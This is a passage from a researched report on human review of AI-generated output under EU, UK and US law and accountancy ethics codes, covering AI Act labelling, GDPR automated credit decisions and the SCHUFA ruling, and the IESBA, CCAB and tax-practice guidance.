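The Commission does not specify how much fact-checking is enough, such as whether a reviewer must trace every figure to its source or may check a sample. In the factory example, checking only the facts stated in the forecast might not reveal the missing letter. Someone who knows the business and examines the substance of the forecast is more likely to find it, and the guidelines seem to require that kind of review. A court could accept a less thorough review, since Article 50(4) itself mentions only "a process of human review" and sets no standard for it.

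Editorial responsibility is easier to establish. It means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review, and either an individual or a company can hold it. The Commission wants the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible to be easy to find, for example in a website's legal information. Most companies that publish accounts already provide these details.

The exception in effect treats a reviewed AI text like one that a person wrote. The case for this is reasonable, because readers would soon learn very little from a label that appeared on every document AI had helped write. But it depends on reviewers finding errors. If they miss them, readers get a faulty text and no notice that an AI system wrote it.

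### Records and the code of practice

The Commission does not prescribe a form for recording a review. Deployers can point to the professional standards they follow, or they can sign the code of practice, which is voluntary. Unless they are media companies with their own editorial standards, signatories commit to a written policy that covers two things:

- the name, role and contact details of the person or organisation with editorial responsibility
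- the procedures and staff that the firm devotes to reviewing texts before publication.

Bontcheva and colleagues state that signatories do not have to document each review. This saves work for a firm that publishes every day, but if an authority asks whether anyone checked a particular report, a review policy shows only that someone should have. For a document as important as an annual report, it would be prudent to record who reviewed it, when and against which sources. Accountants are used to keeping such records.

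The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both found the code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, although signing it is not conclusive proof. A firm that does not sign must show that its own measures work, and the Commission suggests that it compare them with the code and identify any gaps. The firm should also expect more questions from the authorities.

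By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one of the code's two sections, according to the European Commission (2026). The 103 signatories of the section for providers include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The section for deployers has 219 signatories, many of them marketing agencies, news sites and small technology firms. The European Court of Auditors and the National Bank of Romania have signed it, but none of the four largest accounting networks has.

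### Four documents

If a listed company uses AI to draft the commentary in its half-year results announcement, the text almost certainly needs a label unless a human reviews it. The Commission's examples of such text include AI-manipulated corporate reports that contain investor information and appear on a listed company's website. The company can normally rely on the human-review exception because finance staff check the figures and the board approves the release.

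A company loses the exception if someone has an AI tool change the text after the review, for example by shortening the chief executive's statement an hour after the board meeting. It would presumably regain the exception if a competent person reviewed the new version. The Commission exempts AI translations from machine-readable marking, but its examples of text that qualifies for the review exception include an AI-supported translation that a person has checked. This suggests that an unchecked translation needs a label, so a company that reports in French and English should have someone review both versions.

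The same points apply to the narrative part of a listed company's annual report. The Commission gives a similar example in which a listed company publishes an AI-generated sustainability report without a label after professionals in relevant functions, such as compliance, have reviewed it.

Statutory accounts less clearly count as text on a matter of public interest. EU law requires companies to publish accounts so that outsiders can read them, and the Commission's example of corporate reports does not separate the accounts from the commentary around them. But Article 50(4) depends on the purpose of publication. Directors publish accounts mainly because the law requires it, and the main readers are shareholders and creditors. A small family business's accounts may be on a public register, but they are unlikely to merit public debate.

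On the most plausible reading, coverage depends on the company's importance. The accounts of a listed company, a large bank or a water supplier would be covered, but the bakery's would not. It is unclear whether those of large private companies would be, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. For most of these companies the doubt has little practical effect, because directors have to approve the accounts anyway and a real check beforehand would satisfy the exception. It matters more to a company that publishes AI-written notes to its accounts without anyone reading them.

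The labelling duty has a further gap when applied to accounts. Suppose the manager in the factory example writes the note on the factory's value herself but takes the figure from the AI forecast. Article 50(4) concerns AI-generated or manipulated text, so it probably does not cover her sentence, and investors would see no label on the part of the accounts that most needed checking.

A broker's research note is published in the Commission's sense if it is on a free website or any subscriber can read it. A note for a dozen fund managers is probably private, but the boundary is unclear because the Commission gives no number. Whether the labelling duty applies also depends on the subject. A forecast of inflation is a matter of public interest, but one small toolmaker's order book may not be. If the duty covers the note, the exception can apply when an analyst checks the facts and the broker accepts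 editorial responsibility.

If the broker's AI system instead writes a separate note for each client on request, Article 50(4) does not apply. The Commission treats a chatbot's news summary the same way when only the user who asked for it can see it. The system's provider must still tell users that they are dealing with AI and mark the output, but nobody has to review the note or put a visible label on it.

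The labelling duty does not cover a private advice letter. The Commission gives the example of a consultant who uses AI to alter regulatory compliance advice for a client. Article 50 does not require the consultant to tell the client about the AI or to check what it wrote. Other rules may still require disclosure, checking or both, and some courts ask lawyers to declare their use of AI in filings.

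An adviser who knows that a letter will become public, such as an opinion on the fairness of a takeover price that shareholders will read, should treat it as a published text and agree with the client on who will review it. If a client unexpectedly publishes a private letter, neither the adviser nor the client seems to be in breach, because the adviser did not write it for the public and the client is not a deployer if it only passed the text on.

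### Dates, older systems and fines

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, Article 50(1) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking, Article 50(2) | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market or in service before 2 August |
| Labelling published text, Article 50(4) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

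The Omnibus Regulation provides the extra four months for marking. Sources differ on whether the duties on chatbots and deep fakes cover older systems. Mondaq (2026) describes these duties as applying to systems that reach the market after 2 August 2026, while the Commission says every system in scope had to comply on that date, regardless of age. The Commission's view fits the legislation better, because the Omnibus provides a transition only for marking and the Act's older exemption for existing systems covers only the high-risk requirements.

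For text, the date of publication determines whether the duty applies. A company that generates a report in July 2026 and publishes it in September must label it or have it reviewed, but does not have to label reports it published before 2 August.

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is the same as for the main high-risk duties. Anyone who believes a firm has broken the rules can complain to a market surveillance authority. An authority may reduce a fine for a firm that has carried out its commitments under the code.

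### AI literacy under Article 4

A reviewer who understands accounting may still not know how language models go wrong. Article 4 of the AI Act, which in its original form has applied since 2 February 2025, requires providers and deployers to do what they can to ensure that staff who work with AI systems have enough of this kind of knowledge, which it calls AI literacy. The duty applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so it covers an audit firm's anomaly detector and a lawyer's drafting tool, but it does not require anyone to check an output.

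In its Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing this duty with one on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. The Commission's guidelines of July 2026, issued after the EU legislature adopted the Omnibus, still describe the literacy requirements as applying to providers and deployers. This is good evidence that firms still have a duty, but it does not show how demanding the duty now is. Firms should check the amended wording of Article 4 before cutting back any training.

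Training also matters under Article 50. A firm that builds an internal assistant does not need to tell staff that the assistant is AI if this is obvious to them, but the Commission's example assumes that staff are properly trained and AI-literate. Bontcheva and colleagues also have signatories explain the rules to staff and contractors who handle labelling. An employee who knows the rules is less likely to use a chatbot to revise a results announcement after it has been approved.

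## Automated decisions about individuals: what counts as meaningful human involvement

When a bank refuses someone a loan, data protection law gives that person rights that a reader of company accounts does not have. Many of these rights depend on whether anyone at the bank took a real part in the decision. Human involvement is meaningful if it is enough that the decision no longer counts as solely automated. EU legislation does not define meaningful human involvement, UK legislation uses the phrase but barely explains it, and California lists what a reviewer must know, examine and be able to change.

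Suppose a teacher applies to a bank for a €12,000 loan to replace her car. The bank buys a score from a credit agency and normally refuses anyone who scores below 50 out of 100. She scores 41 because the agency has confused her with someone who did not pay a phone bill. The agency's report lists the debt at an address that appears nowhere else in her file, and her payslips show that she can afford the repayments. Someone who reads the whole file could notice the mistake.

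### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals, which explain its purpose, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

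Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition in principle. The bank can breach it even if the teacher never objects. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented.

If the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the teacher obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The court expects national laws that authorise automated decisions to provide the same safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

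If a loan officer takes a real part in a lending decision, Article 22 does not apply to it. If nobody does, the bank needs an exception and must have someone available to reconsider a refusal afterwards. This gives the bank a reason to have someone review the credit score in name only, because a decision that counts as human carries none of the Article 22 safeguards.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are not binding, and they do not specify how long a reviewer should spend on a file or how often to expect disagreement with the machine.

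### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The CJEU's leading judgment on Article 22, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to repay by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her.

OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse refused to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

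The court said yes, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It worked through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The court interpreted this broadly enough to include the result of a credit score calculation.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question put to the court described it as automated.
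3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, so the score significantly affected the applicant.

The court was also concerned that an applicant could be refused credit because of a score that nobody had to explain to her. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, a credit agency would not have to explain its scores under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The lender might have to, but it generally would not have the information.

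Under the judgment, an agency in SCHUFA's position can still produce credit scores, but only if one of the three exceptions applies. German law has a provision on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was sufficient because it regulates only the use of scores, not their production. The Court of Justice left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the provision authorises scoring and meets the GDPR's other requirements.

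### How strongly is "strongly"?

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could therefore be a decision when sent to a bank that nearly always follows the agency's scores, but only information when sent to one that does not. The agency may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with.

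A commentary on Mondaq raises the question of what drawing strongly on a score means in practice, and the judgment gives no percentage. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the teacher's bank with scores below 50. If the bank refuses 990 of them, the score determines the result. If it looks at their income and savings and refuses 600, the score is probably one factor among several. If it refuses 900, a court could decide either way.

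The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of how much thought the bank's staff give to each case, because an accurate score will be low for many people whom a careful officer would refuse anyway. The Court of Justice found it enough that a low score nearly always led to refusal, and did not examine whether anyone at the lender had read OQ's file.

The law is less clear when a bank calculates the score itself. The court's broad definition of a decision would cover an in-house score, but its argument about a gap in protection is weaker because the bank both makes the decision and holds the information needed to explain it. If a loan officer really does decide, one could reasonably argue that the score is a preparatory step. If she follows the score automatically, the bank's refusal is solely automated and Article 22 applies anyway.

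### The explanation the person is entitled to

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, someone subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The court considered what this means in a case about an even smaller sum. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, a 2025 post on the blog Recent Developments in European Consumer Law, her score was in fact good.

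An Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by neither explaining its automated credit assessment of a customer nor justifying its failure to do so. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling did not know exactly what the company had to provide. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that explanation would be neither concise nor intelligible.

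The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The agency might tell the teacher that she would have scored 68 without the unpaid phone bill. She would then know which entry to dispute. If the agency said only that it considers payment history, income and existing debts, she would not know that anything was wrong.

A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. SCHUFA's reply to OQ would therefore be harder to defend today.

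The explanation can also help whoever reviews a refusal. A loan officer who sees only the number 41 can compare it with the payslips, but she cannot tell why it is so low. If the bank's contract with the agency gives it no right to the underlying information, the bank will struggle to show that she considered all the relevant data.

### Consumer credit: human intervention on request

The new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right that does not depend on whether the decision was solely automated. Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The bank cannot avoid it by having an officer make the final decision. The consumer can:

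- obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- express her point of view to the lender
- request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

The lender must tell consumers about the right to human assessment. When it rejects an application, it must say so without delay and, if it based the assessment on automated processing, explain this right and how to contest the decision.

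The directive requires a person to look at the teacher's file only after she asks, so it does not stop an unchecked refusal from going out. It also does not say who should carry out the review, what they must read or how quickly they must reply. Because it entitles her to "obtain" human intervention, a bank that merely logged her request would be in breach, but one that reviewed the file badly could still claim to have complied.

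A reviewer also cannot approve the teacher's loan out of sympathy. Under Article 18, a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations. Before changing the decision, the reviewer therefore has to correct the assessment by removing the stranger's debt or giving proper weight to the payslips. Article 18 supports these corrections because it requires relevant and accurate information on the applicant's finances and forbids lenders to rely exclusively on credit history.

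Guillem Izquierdo, in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, doubts that the safeguards will do much for consumers. One reason for doubt is that consumers must invoke them. Many who are turned down will apply elsewhere instead, and those who ask for a review may find that the bank knows little about how the agency produced the score. The directive makes the lender responsible for the explanation, so a bank that buys scores needs a contract that lets it obtain one from the agency.

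The right was due to apply from 20 November 2026. Because it comes from a European Union directive, each member state has to put it into national law, and a consumer will normally rely on the national version. The directive does not cover loans secured by a mortgage, so if the teacher needed one to buy a flat, she would have to rely on Article 22 or, once it applies, the AI Act's right to an explanation.

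### Proposals to change Article 22

The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Unlike the changes to the AI Act, the GDPR changes are still going through the legislative process, so Article 22 remains in force as it stood when the court decided SCHUFA.

One of the two changes the Commission wanted was to reword Article 22 to state that solely automated decisions are allowed when certain conditions are met. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The exceptions would stay much the same, but the court based its view that Article 22 is a prohibition partly on the present wording.

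The other change concerns automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. The teacher's bank could have an officer assess every application by hand, so she might argue that an automated decision was not necessary for hers. The proposal would not rule out automation just because a human could also take the decision. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, fears that a company could then justify automation simply by having designed its business around it. The concern is reasonable, but if automation were ruled out whenever a human could decide, the contract exception would hardly ever apply, because a person could take almost any lending decision given enough time.

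Member states rejected the first change and kept the second in a milder form. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council draft that appeared to keep the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the compromise text preserved the prohibition with limited exemptions. The clarification about contracts went into a recital, which guides interpretation but does not create rights or duties, and was still there in the draft the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May.

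The Council approved its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Talks on the final text cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, as the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* explains. A bank planning its lending process for 2027 should therefore work from the existing Article 22.

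### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act sets no threshold for profiling, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

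The Act is more permissive than Article 22. A British lender can generally take significant decisions automatically without relying on one of the three EU exceptions, although restrictions remain for sensitive data. It must tell the applicant about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she wants it. Human involvement therefore usually determines only whether the lender owes her these safeguards, not whether it may automate the decision.

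The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its AI guidance, written under the old Article 22, that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation and consider all the available input data as well as other factors. They also need enough authority and competence to go against the recommendation. A reviewer who routinely applies the recommendation is not meaningfully involved. The guidance is close to the EU guidelines of 2018, and neither is binding or sets a numerical threshold.

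### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has written a more concrete test. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology apply where a business uses such technology to replace human decision-making, or substantially replace it, in significant decisions, which include decisions about lending. A business avoids substantial replacement only if a human reviewer:

1. knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
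2. reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
3. has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

All three are necessary. An experienced credit officer who never opens the file fails the test, and so does one who studies it carefully but has to follow the score. If the technology replaces human decision-making, the business must give notice before using it, explain it on request and, subject to exceptions, let people opt out. One exception applies if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can change the decision. Businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

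The test may matter less to banks than its mention of lending suggests, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. That includes much of what consumers give banks when they apply for loans. If the teacher lived in California, the rules might hardly apply to her application. They are still a useful description of what a real reviewer does.

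Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, takes a different approach. It covers AI systems that are a substantial factor in a consequential decision, such as a decision on a loan, so a business cannot avoid the Act simply by involving a person. Someone who receives an adverse decision can correct errors in their personal data and can appeal. The appeal must allow for human review if that is technically feasible, unless the delay would be against the person's interests, for example because it could endanger their life. The Act does not specify what the human reviewer has to do.

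The Colorado legislature postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026, and proposals to rewrite the Act continued afterwards. A lender should therefore check which version applies, and from what date, before building an appeals process around the 2024 text.

### One refusal, three reviewers

The differences between these tests show up when different people at the same bank review the teacher's refusal, each seeing the same score of 41.

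The first reviewer clicks "approve" on each recommended refusal in her queue. She has the authority to lend and years of experience, but she does not open the teacher's file. The second reads the payslips and the agency's report and notices the strange address. The bank does not let her approve anyone who scores below 50, so she confirms the refusal. The third reads the same documents, asks the teacher about the address, removes the debt from the assessment and approves the loan. She overturns about 40 of every 1,000 recommended refusals.

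| Test | Clicks "approve" | Reads the file but cannot change the result | Can and sometimes does overturn the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 22: does the bank's decision count as human? | No | Probably not | Yes |
| EU, SCHUFA: is the agency's score itself a decision? | Yes, if refusal nearly always follows | Yes, if refusal nearly always follows | Possibly |
| Consumer Credit Directive: would this be an adequate review on request? | No | Probably not | Yes |
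| UK: is there meaningful human involvement? | No | Probably not | Yes |
| California: does the reviewer meet all three conditions? | No | No | Yes, if she knows how to interpret the score |

The second reviewer is the hard case in Europe. Article 22 restricts only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, and the bank could say that a person read every file before the refusal went out. But that reading could not have changed the outcome for the teacher. The EU and UK guidance both require the reviewer to have authority to change the result, and a court would probably agree. California's regulations state this requirement expressly, but the GDPR and the UK Act do not.

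The third reviewer passes every test of her own involvement, but the agency may still have to treat its score as an automated decision. The SCHUFA judgment concerns how strongly the lender relies on the score, and the bank refuses 960 of every 1,000 people with low scores, which might well be "almost all cases". A conscientious reviewer who usually agrees with the score could refuse as many people as a careless one. If the score is an automated decision, the teacher could demand an explanation from the agency under the GDPR, even though a human made the bank's decision.

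None of these rules sets a minimum rate at which reviewers must disagree with the system. A rate of zero over several thousand files would make a regulator suspicious, but a quota would be worse, because reviewers would have to overturn sound refusals to meet it. The rules also set no minimum time per file. Ninety seconds might be plenty for an applicant with no income but far too little for the teacher.

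To prove that its reviewers are meaningfully involved, a bank will need evidence beyond their authority and job titles. It could record what each reviewer read and why she agreed or disagreed with the automated decision, and occasionally add test files with known errors to the queue. If a reviewer approves a test refusal based on a debt that plainly belongs to somebody else, the bank learns that she missed an obvious error. Experiments on reviewers suggest that banks should not assume people will catch such errors.

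## Company accounts and tax advice: the accountants' code of ethics and the people who sign

Someone refused a loan can sometimes insist that a person review the decision, but an investor who doubts a figure in a company's accounts has no such right. Investors depend on the directors and officers who sign the accounts and the accountants who prepare them. The main statutes that make directors and officers responsible for the accounts do not mention AI, but they apply to AI-generated figures too.

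### Directors who approve the accounts

Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, the board approves the annual accounts and a director signs the balance sheet on its behalf. Directors must be satisfied that the accounts give a true and fair view of the company's finances before approving them. A director commits an offence if she knew that approved accounts did not comply with the Act, or was reckless about whether they did, and failed to take reasonable steps to correct them or prevent their approval.

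In the factory example, the directors do not know that the forecast ignores a cancelled contract, so prosecutors would have to prove recklessness, which generally means seeing a risk and unreasonably taking it. Directors who knew that their finance staff were copying AI forecasts into the accounts without reading them might have been reckless. It would be harder to prosecute directors who never asked where the forecast came from, but they could still have breached their separate duty to use reasonable care, skill and diligence.

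How much checking that duty requires is a question of fact that courts were deciding long before generative AI. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia ruled on the directors of the Centro property group, who had approved accounts that showed well over A$1 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management and the outside auditors had also missed the mistake. The court held that each director had to read and understand the accounts and apply what he already knew about the company, and could not leave this to others. Because the court rejected reliance on a finance department and an audit firm, it would be unlikely to accept reliance on a chatbot.

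But the Centro directors knew about the debts, so a careful reading could have revealed the error. The factory's directors may never have heard of the letter ending the contract, and reading the accounts will not help them. Company law does not expect them to search the contracts file themselves, but they need someone else in the company to do it.

### Officers who certify, and the controls behind them

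In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes this arrangement more explicit. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially untrue or misleading statement and its financial statements fairly present the company's position. An officer who does not know that a forecast is wrong can therefore sign honestly.

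The officers also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. Section 404 also requires management to report each year on whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the auditor gives its own opinion on those controls. Most American companies assess their controls against a general framework from COSO, a committee of accounting and auditing bodies.

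These are responsibility rules, but a company can hardly comply with them without creating checks. If the factory's owner were listed in New York, its finance team might proceed like this:

1. It identifies what could go wrong, such as a forecast that leaves out a change to a contract.
2. It designs a control. Before anyone posts the entry, a reviewer compares the forecast receipts with the contracts file, including recent letters.
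3. The reviewer records what she compared and what she found.
4. Someone tests during the year whether she really does this.

If the reviewer only clicks "approve", the control is deficient. The deficiency becomes a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that a material error would get through. Management then cannot report that its controls are effective and must disclose the weakness to investors, even if every AI forecast that year was right.

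The company still decides how to design the check. It needs reasonable assurance about material errors, so it could check small AI-generated entries by sampling. The UK has moved some way towards the American approach. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, boards should declare whether their material controls were effective for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, but a company may depart from this if it explains why. Most private companies in both countries face no comparable requirement, so their accountants' professional duties matter more.

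### What the accountants' code requires

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that national bodies adopt, often with changes. The code covers accountants in ordinary companies as well as those in accounting firms. IESBA's *Technology-related Revisions to the Code* (2023) took effect on 15 December 2024, apart from the changes to auditor independence, which apply to audits of periods beginning on or after that date. The revisions cover any technology, so they do not depend on a definition of AI.

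An accountant must comply with the paragraphs marked "R", which are requirements. Paragraphs marked "A" are application material. They impose no requirements, but an accountant has to consider them to apply the requirements properly.

| Subject | Requirement | Application material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objectivity (R112.1) | Judgement must not be compromised by "undue reliance on" technology, among other things | Explains how to apply the principle |
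| Competence (R113.1) | Maintain the knowledge and skill that competent service requires | This takes continuing awareness of relevant developments in technology |
| Applying the code's framework (R120.5) | Have "an inquiring mind" and exercise professional judgement | Lists automation bias among the biases that can affect judgement |
| Using technology's output inside a company (Section 220) | Use professional judgement to decide on the "steps to take, if any" | Lists factors to consider |
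| Using technology's output in public practice (Section 320) | Decide whether the use is appropriate for the intended purpose | Lists similar factors |

Some of these provisions predate the 2023 revisions. IESBA (2026) describes those on an inquiring mind and automation bias as existing provisions that support the newer material.

The factors an accountant should consider before using an output include whether she can understand and explain the technology, or has access to an expert who can, and whether anyone has tested it for that purpose. She should also consider the employer's controls over the tool and the quality of its input data. Data quality matters most in the factory example, because an accountant who asked which documents the tool had processed might have discovered that they included the contracts but none of the correspondence.

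Buttery (2026), in *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI*, states much of this more strictly. Writing for ICAS, the Scottish institute of chartered accountants, she says accountants must assess fitness for purpose, understand limitations and assumptions, and evaluate data quality and potential bias. This is sound advice, but most of her items correspond to factors in the application material. The requirement itself is to exercise judgement, and the words "if any" allow an accountant inside a company to conclude that no further step is necessary.

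She could not reach that conclusion lightly, because the steps have to be enough for her to meet her other duties under Section 220, including the duty to represent the facts accurately and completely in all material respects. Doing nothing would be hard to defend for a forecast that decides whether the company reports a £2 million loss, but it might be reasonable for an AI tool that sorts invoices by date. The code therefore contains a duty to check, but the person doing the checking largely decides its extent.

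Australia's version, APES 110, has included the technology provisions since 1 January 2025. *Ensuring accountants' compliance with new technology revisions* (Tse, 2025) reports that the Accounting Professional & Ethical Standards Board (APESB), which issues the code, emphasised that practitioners must critically assess and verify any AI-generated information they use or produce for a professional activity. APESB also advised them to declare any use of AI, including the methods behind reports in valuation, forensic accounting and corporate finance. An accountant accused of misconduct could point out that this is the board's explanation of the code and that the code itself leaves more to her judgement, but a disciplinary panel would probably still want to know why she had ignored the board's advice.

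### The 2026 staff publication

IESBA has decided not to change the code again for now and is issuing guidance instead. It argues, with Buttery's support, that a rule for each new tool would fragment the code and soon leave it out of date, and that accountants need time to absorb the 2023 revisions. The board discussed a draft in June 2026, according to APESB's *Jun 2026 IESBA Meeting Highlights* (2026), and the staff published the non-binding *Emerging Technologies* on 15 July.

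The staff organised their guidance around seven characteristics that can create or increase ethical risks. ICAEW's *Seven ways technology can challenge ethics* (2026), from the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, defines each of them. Four bear most directly on someone checking an AI output:

- **Opacity** makes it hard to see the errors and assumptions built into a system. The manager can read the forecast but not trace why the tool chose its growth rate.
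- **Non-determinism** means that she may get another figure if she runs the forecast again, and then has to decide what either figure is worth.
- **Perpetual adaptivity** means that a system can change its behaviour in response to new inputs or feedback. Her tests from last year may no longer describe the tool she is using.
- **Autonomy** lets a system finish several steps before she sees anything.

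The others are dependence on data, scalability and speed. Scalability and speed together make human checking harder. A tool that forecasts receipts for 300 factories in an hour can repeat one mistake 300 times, while the reviewer still reads at the same speed.

*IESBA issues guidance on the ethical implications of emerging technologies* (Buttery, 2026) explains that an accountant should understand a technology well enough to judge whether using it is appropriate and whether she can rely on its output. She has to keep that understanding up to date, because suppliers may change their software without fully explaining the change. IESBA (2026) states that accountants remain responsible for their judgements and decisions at any level of automation. It also says that its next technology publication will deal with AI. IESBA planned to issue that guidance in the last quarter of 2026 and does not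 appear to have done so yet.

The case for leaving the code alone is fairly strong, because the present wording already covers agents and tools that did not exist when IESBA wrote it. But two honest accountants can read the same paragraph and do very different amounts of checking. Accountants seem to notice the difficulty. Vietnam Investment Review's *AI revolution testing ethical standards in accountancy* reports a survey by ACCA, another accountancy body, of 1,178 finance professionals, published in October 2026. AI was among the top three ethical challenges for 61 per cent, up from 32 per cent in 2024. Although 89 per cent said they applied scepticism and ethical judgement when using AI, this figure is self-reported, and few accountants would say they did not.

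### A stricter draft in the UK and Ireland

Five British and Irish accountancy bodies have proposed more specific guidance that builds on the IESBA code. Their consultation draft, CCAB's *Statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (June 2026), advises accountants never to take an AI output at face value and always to verify AI-generated data against authoritative sources. It also advises them to disclose their use of AI in the engagement letter, which sets out the terms of their work for a client.

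CCAB's strictest passage says accountants should ensure that AI-generated outputs are "fully checked and validated" before they go to a court or into the public domain, where outsiders may rely on them. This seems to cover published company accounts. A manager who applied this standard to the factory forecast would have to do more than decide that the tool was generally suitable, though that might be enough under the code alone. But CCAB does not explain what "fully" means, or whether it includes looking for omissions.

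CCAB bases its advice on the existing code, which forbids accountants to associate themselves with recklessly produced information. It applies this rule to AI outputs that nobody has adequately validated. An accountant who discovers that she is associated with such information must take steps to dissociate herself from it. For AI agents, CCAB proposes "constrained autonomy", in which the accountant sets the limits, monitors the agent and has a way to stop it. She remains professionally responsible for the outcome.

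CCAB produced the statement partly with AI. It gave several tools the IESBA code, material from professional bodies and an early human draft, combined their outputs, and had its ethics group and technical specialists check the result. The reviewers missed typing errors in the published version, which mentions limitations on the use of "the took" and warns that agents should not "beach" ethical principles. People are more likely than language models to make such errors. *AI ethics and compliance*, a guide from the accounting software company Sage, says the draft statement was due for discussion at an online event on 25 September 2026, so its wording may change.

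### Tax advisers

A tax adviser's client usually signs the return and remains liable for the tax if the return is wrong. The adviser's duties come mainly from her profession or from the tax authority she practises before.

In the UK, seven professional bodies maintain a code called Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation (PCRT). Members must comply with it when they do tax work (Cattell, 2026, *Professional bodies publish guidance on using AI for tax work*). On 19 January 2026 the bodies added topical guidance on AI. It covers members in business and government as well as those in practice (ICAEW, 2026, *Application of PCRT to the ethical use of artificial intelligence tools*). The guidance helps members apply PCRT but does not replace it, so a complaint would normally have to rest on PCRT itself.

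ACCA's *New PCRT guidance issued* stresses that AI outputs alone are not authoritative tax or legal advice, and that firms should have safeguards against unchecked use. An adviser who asks a chatbot whether a client can claim relief for research costs therefore needs to find the legislation or HMRC guidance behind the answer. The British magazine Tax Adviser advises firms to ensure that all AI-assisted work is properly reviewed and supported. Many people who sell tax advice belong to none of the seven bodies. PCRT does not bind them, but HMRC's own standard for agents reflects it, according to *AI ethics and compliance*.

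US Treasury Circular 230 governs lawyers, accountants and other practitioners who represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). On 24 June 2026 the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility, which enforces the circular, issued an alert on how it applies to generative AI. According to Mondaq's *IRS Office Of Professional Responsibility (OPR) Issues AI Guidance*, the alert's main requirement is that practitioners thoroughly review all AI-created documents, and any AI-created language in their own writing, before sending them to a client or the IRS. They must verify the facts, citations and calculations the AI produced.

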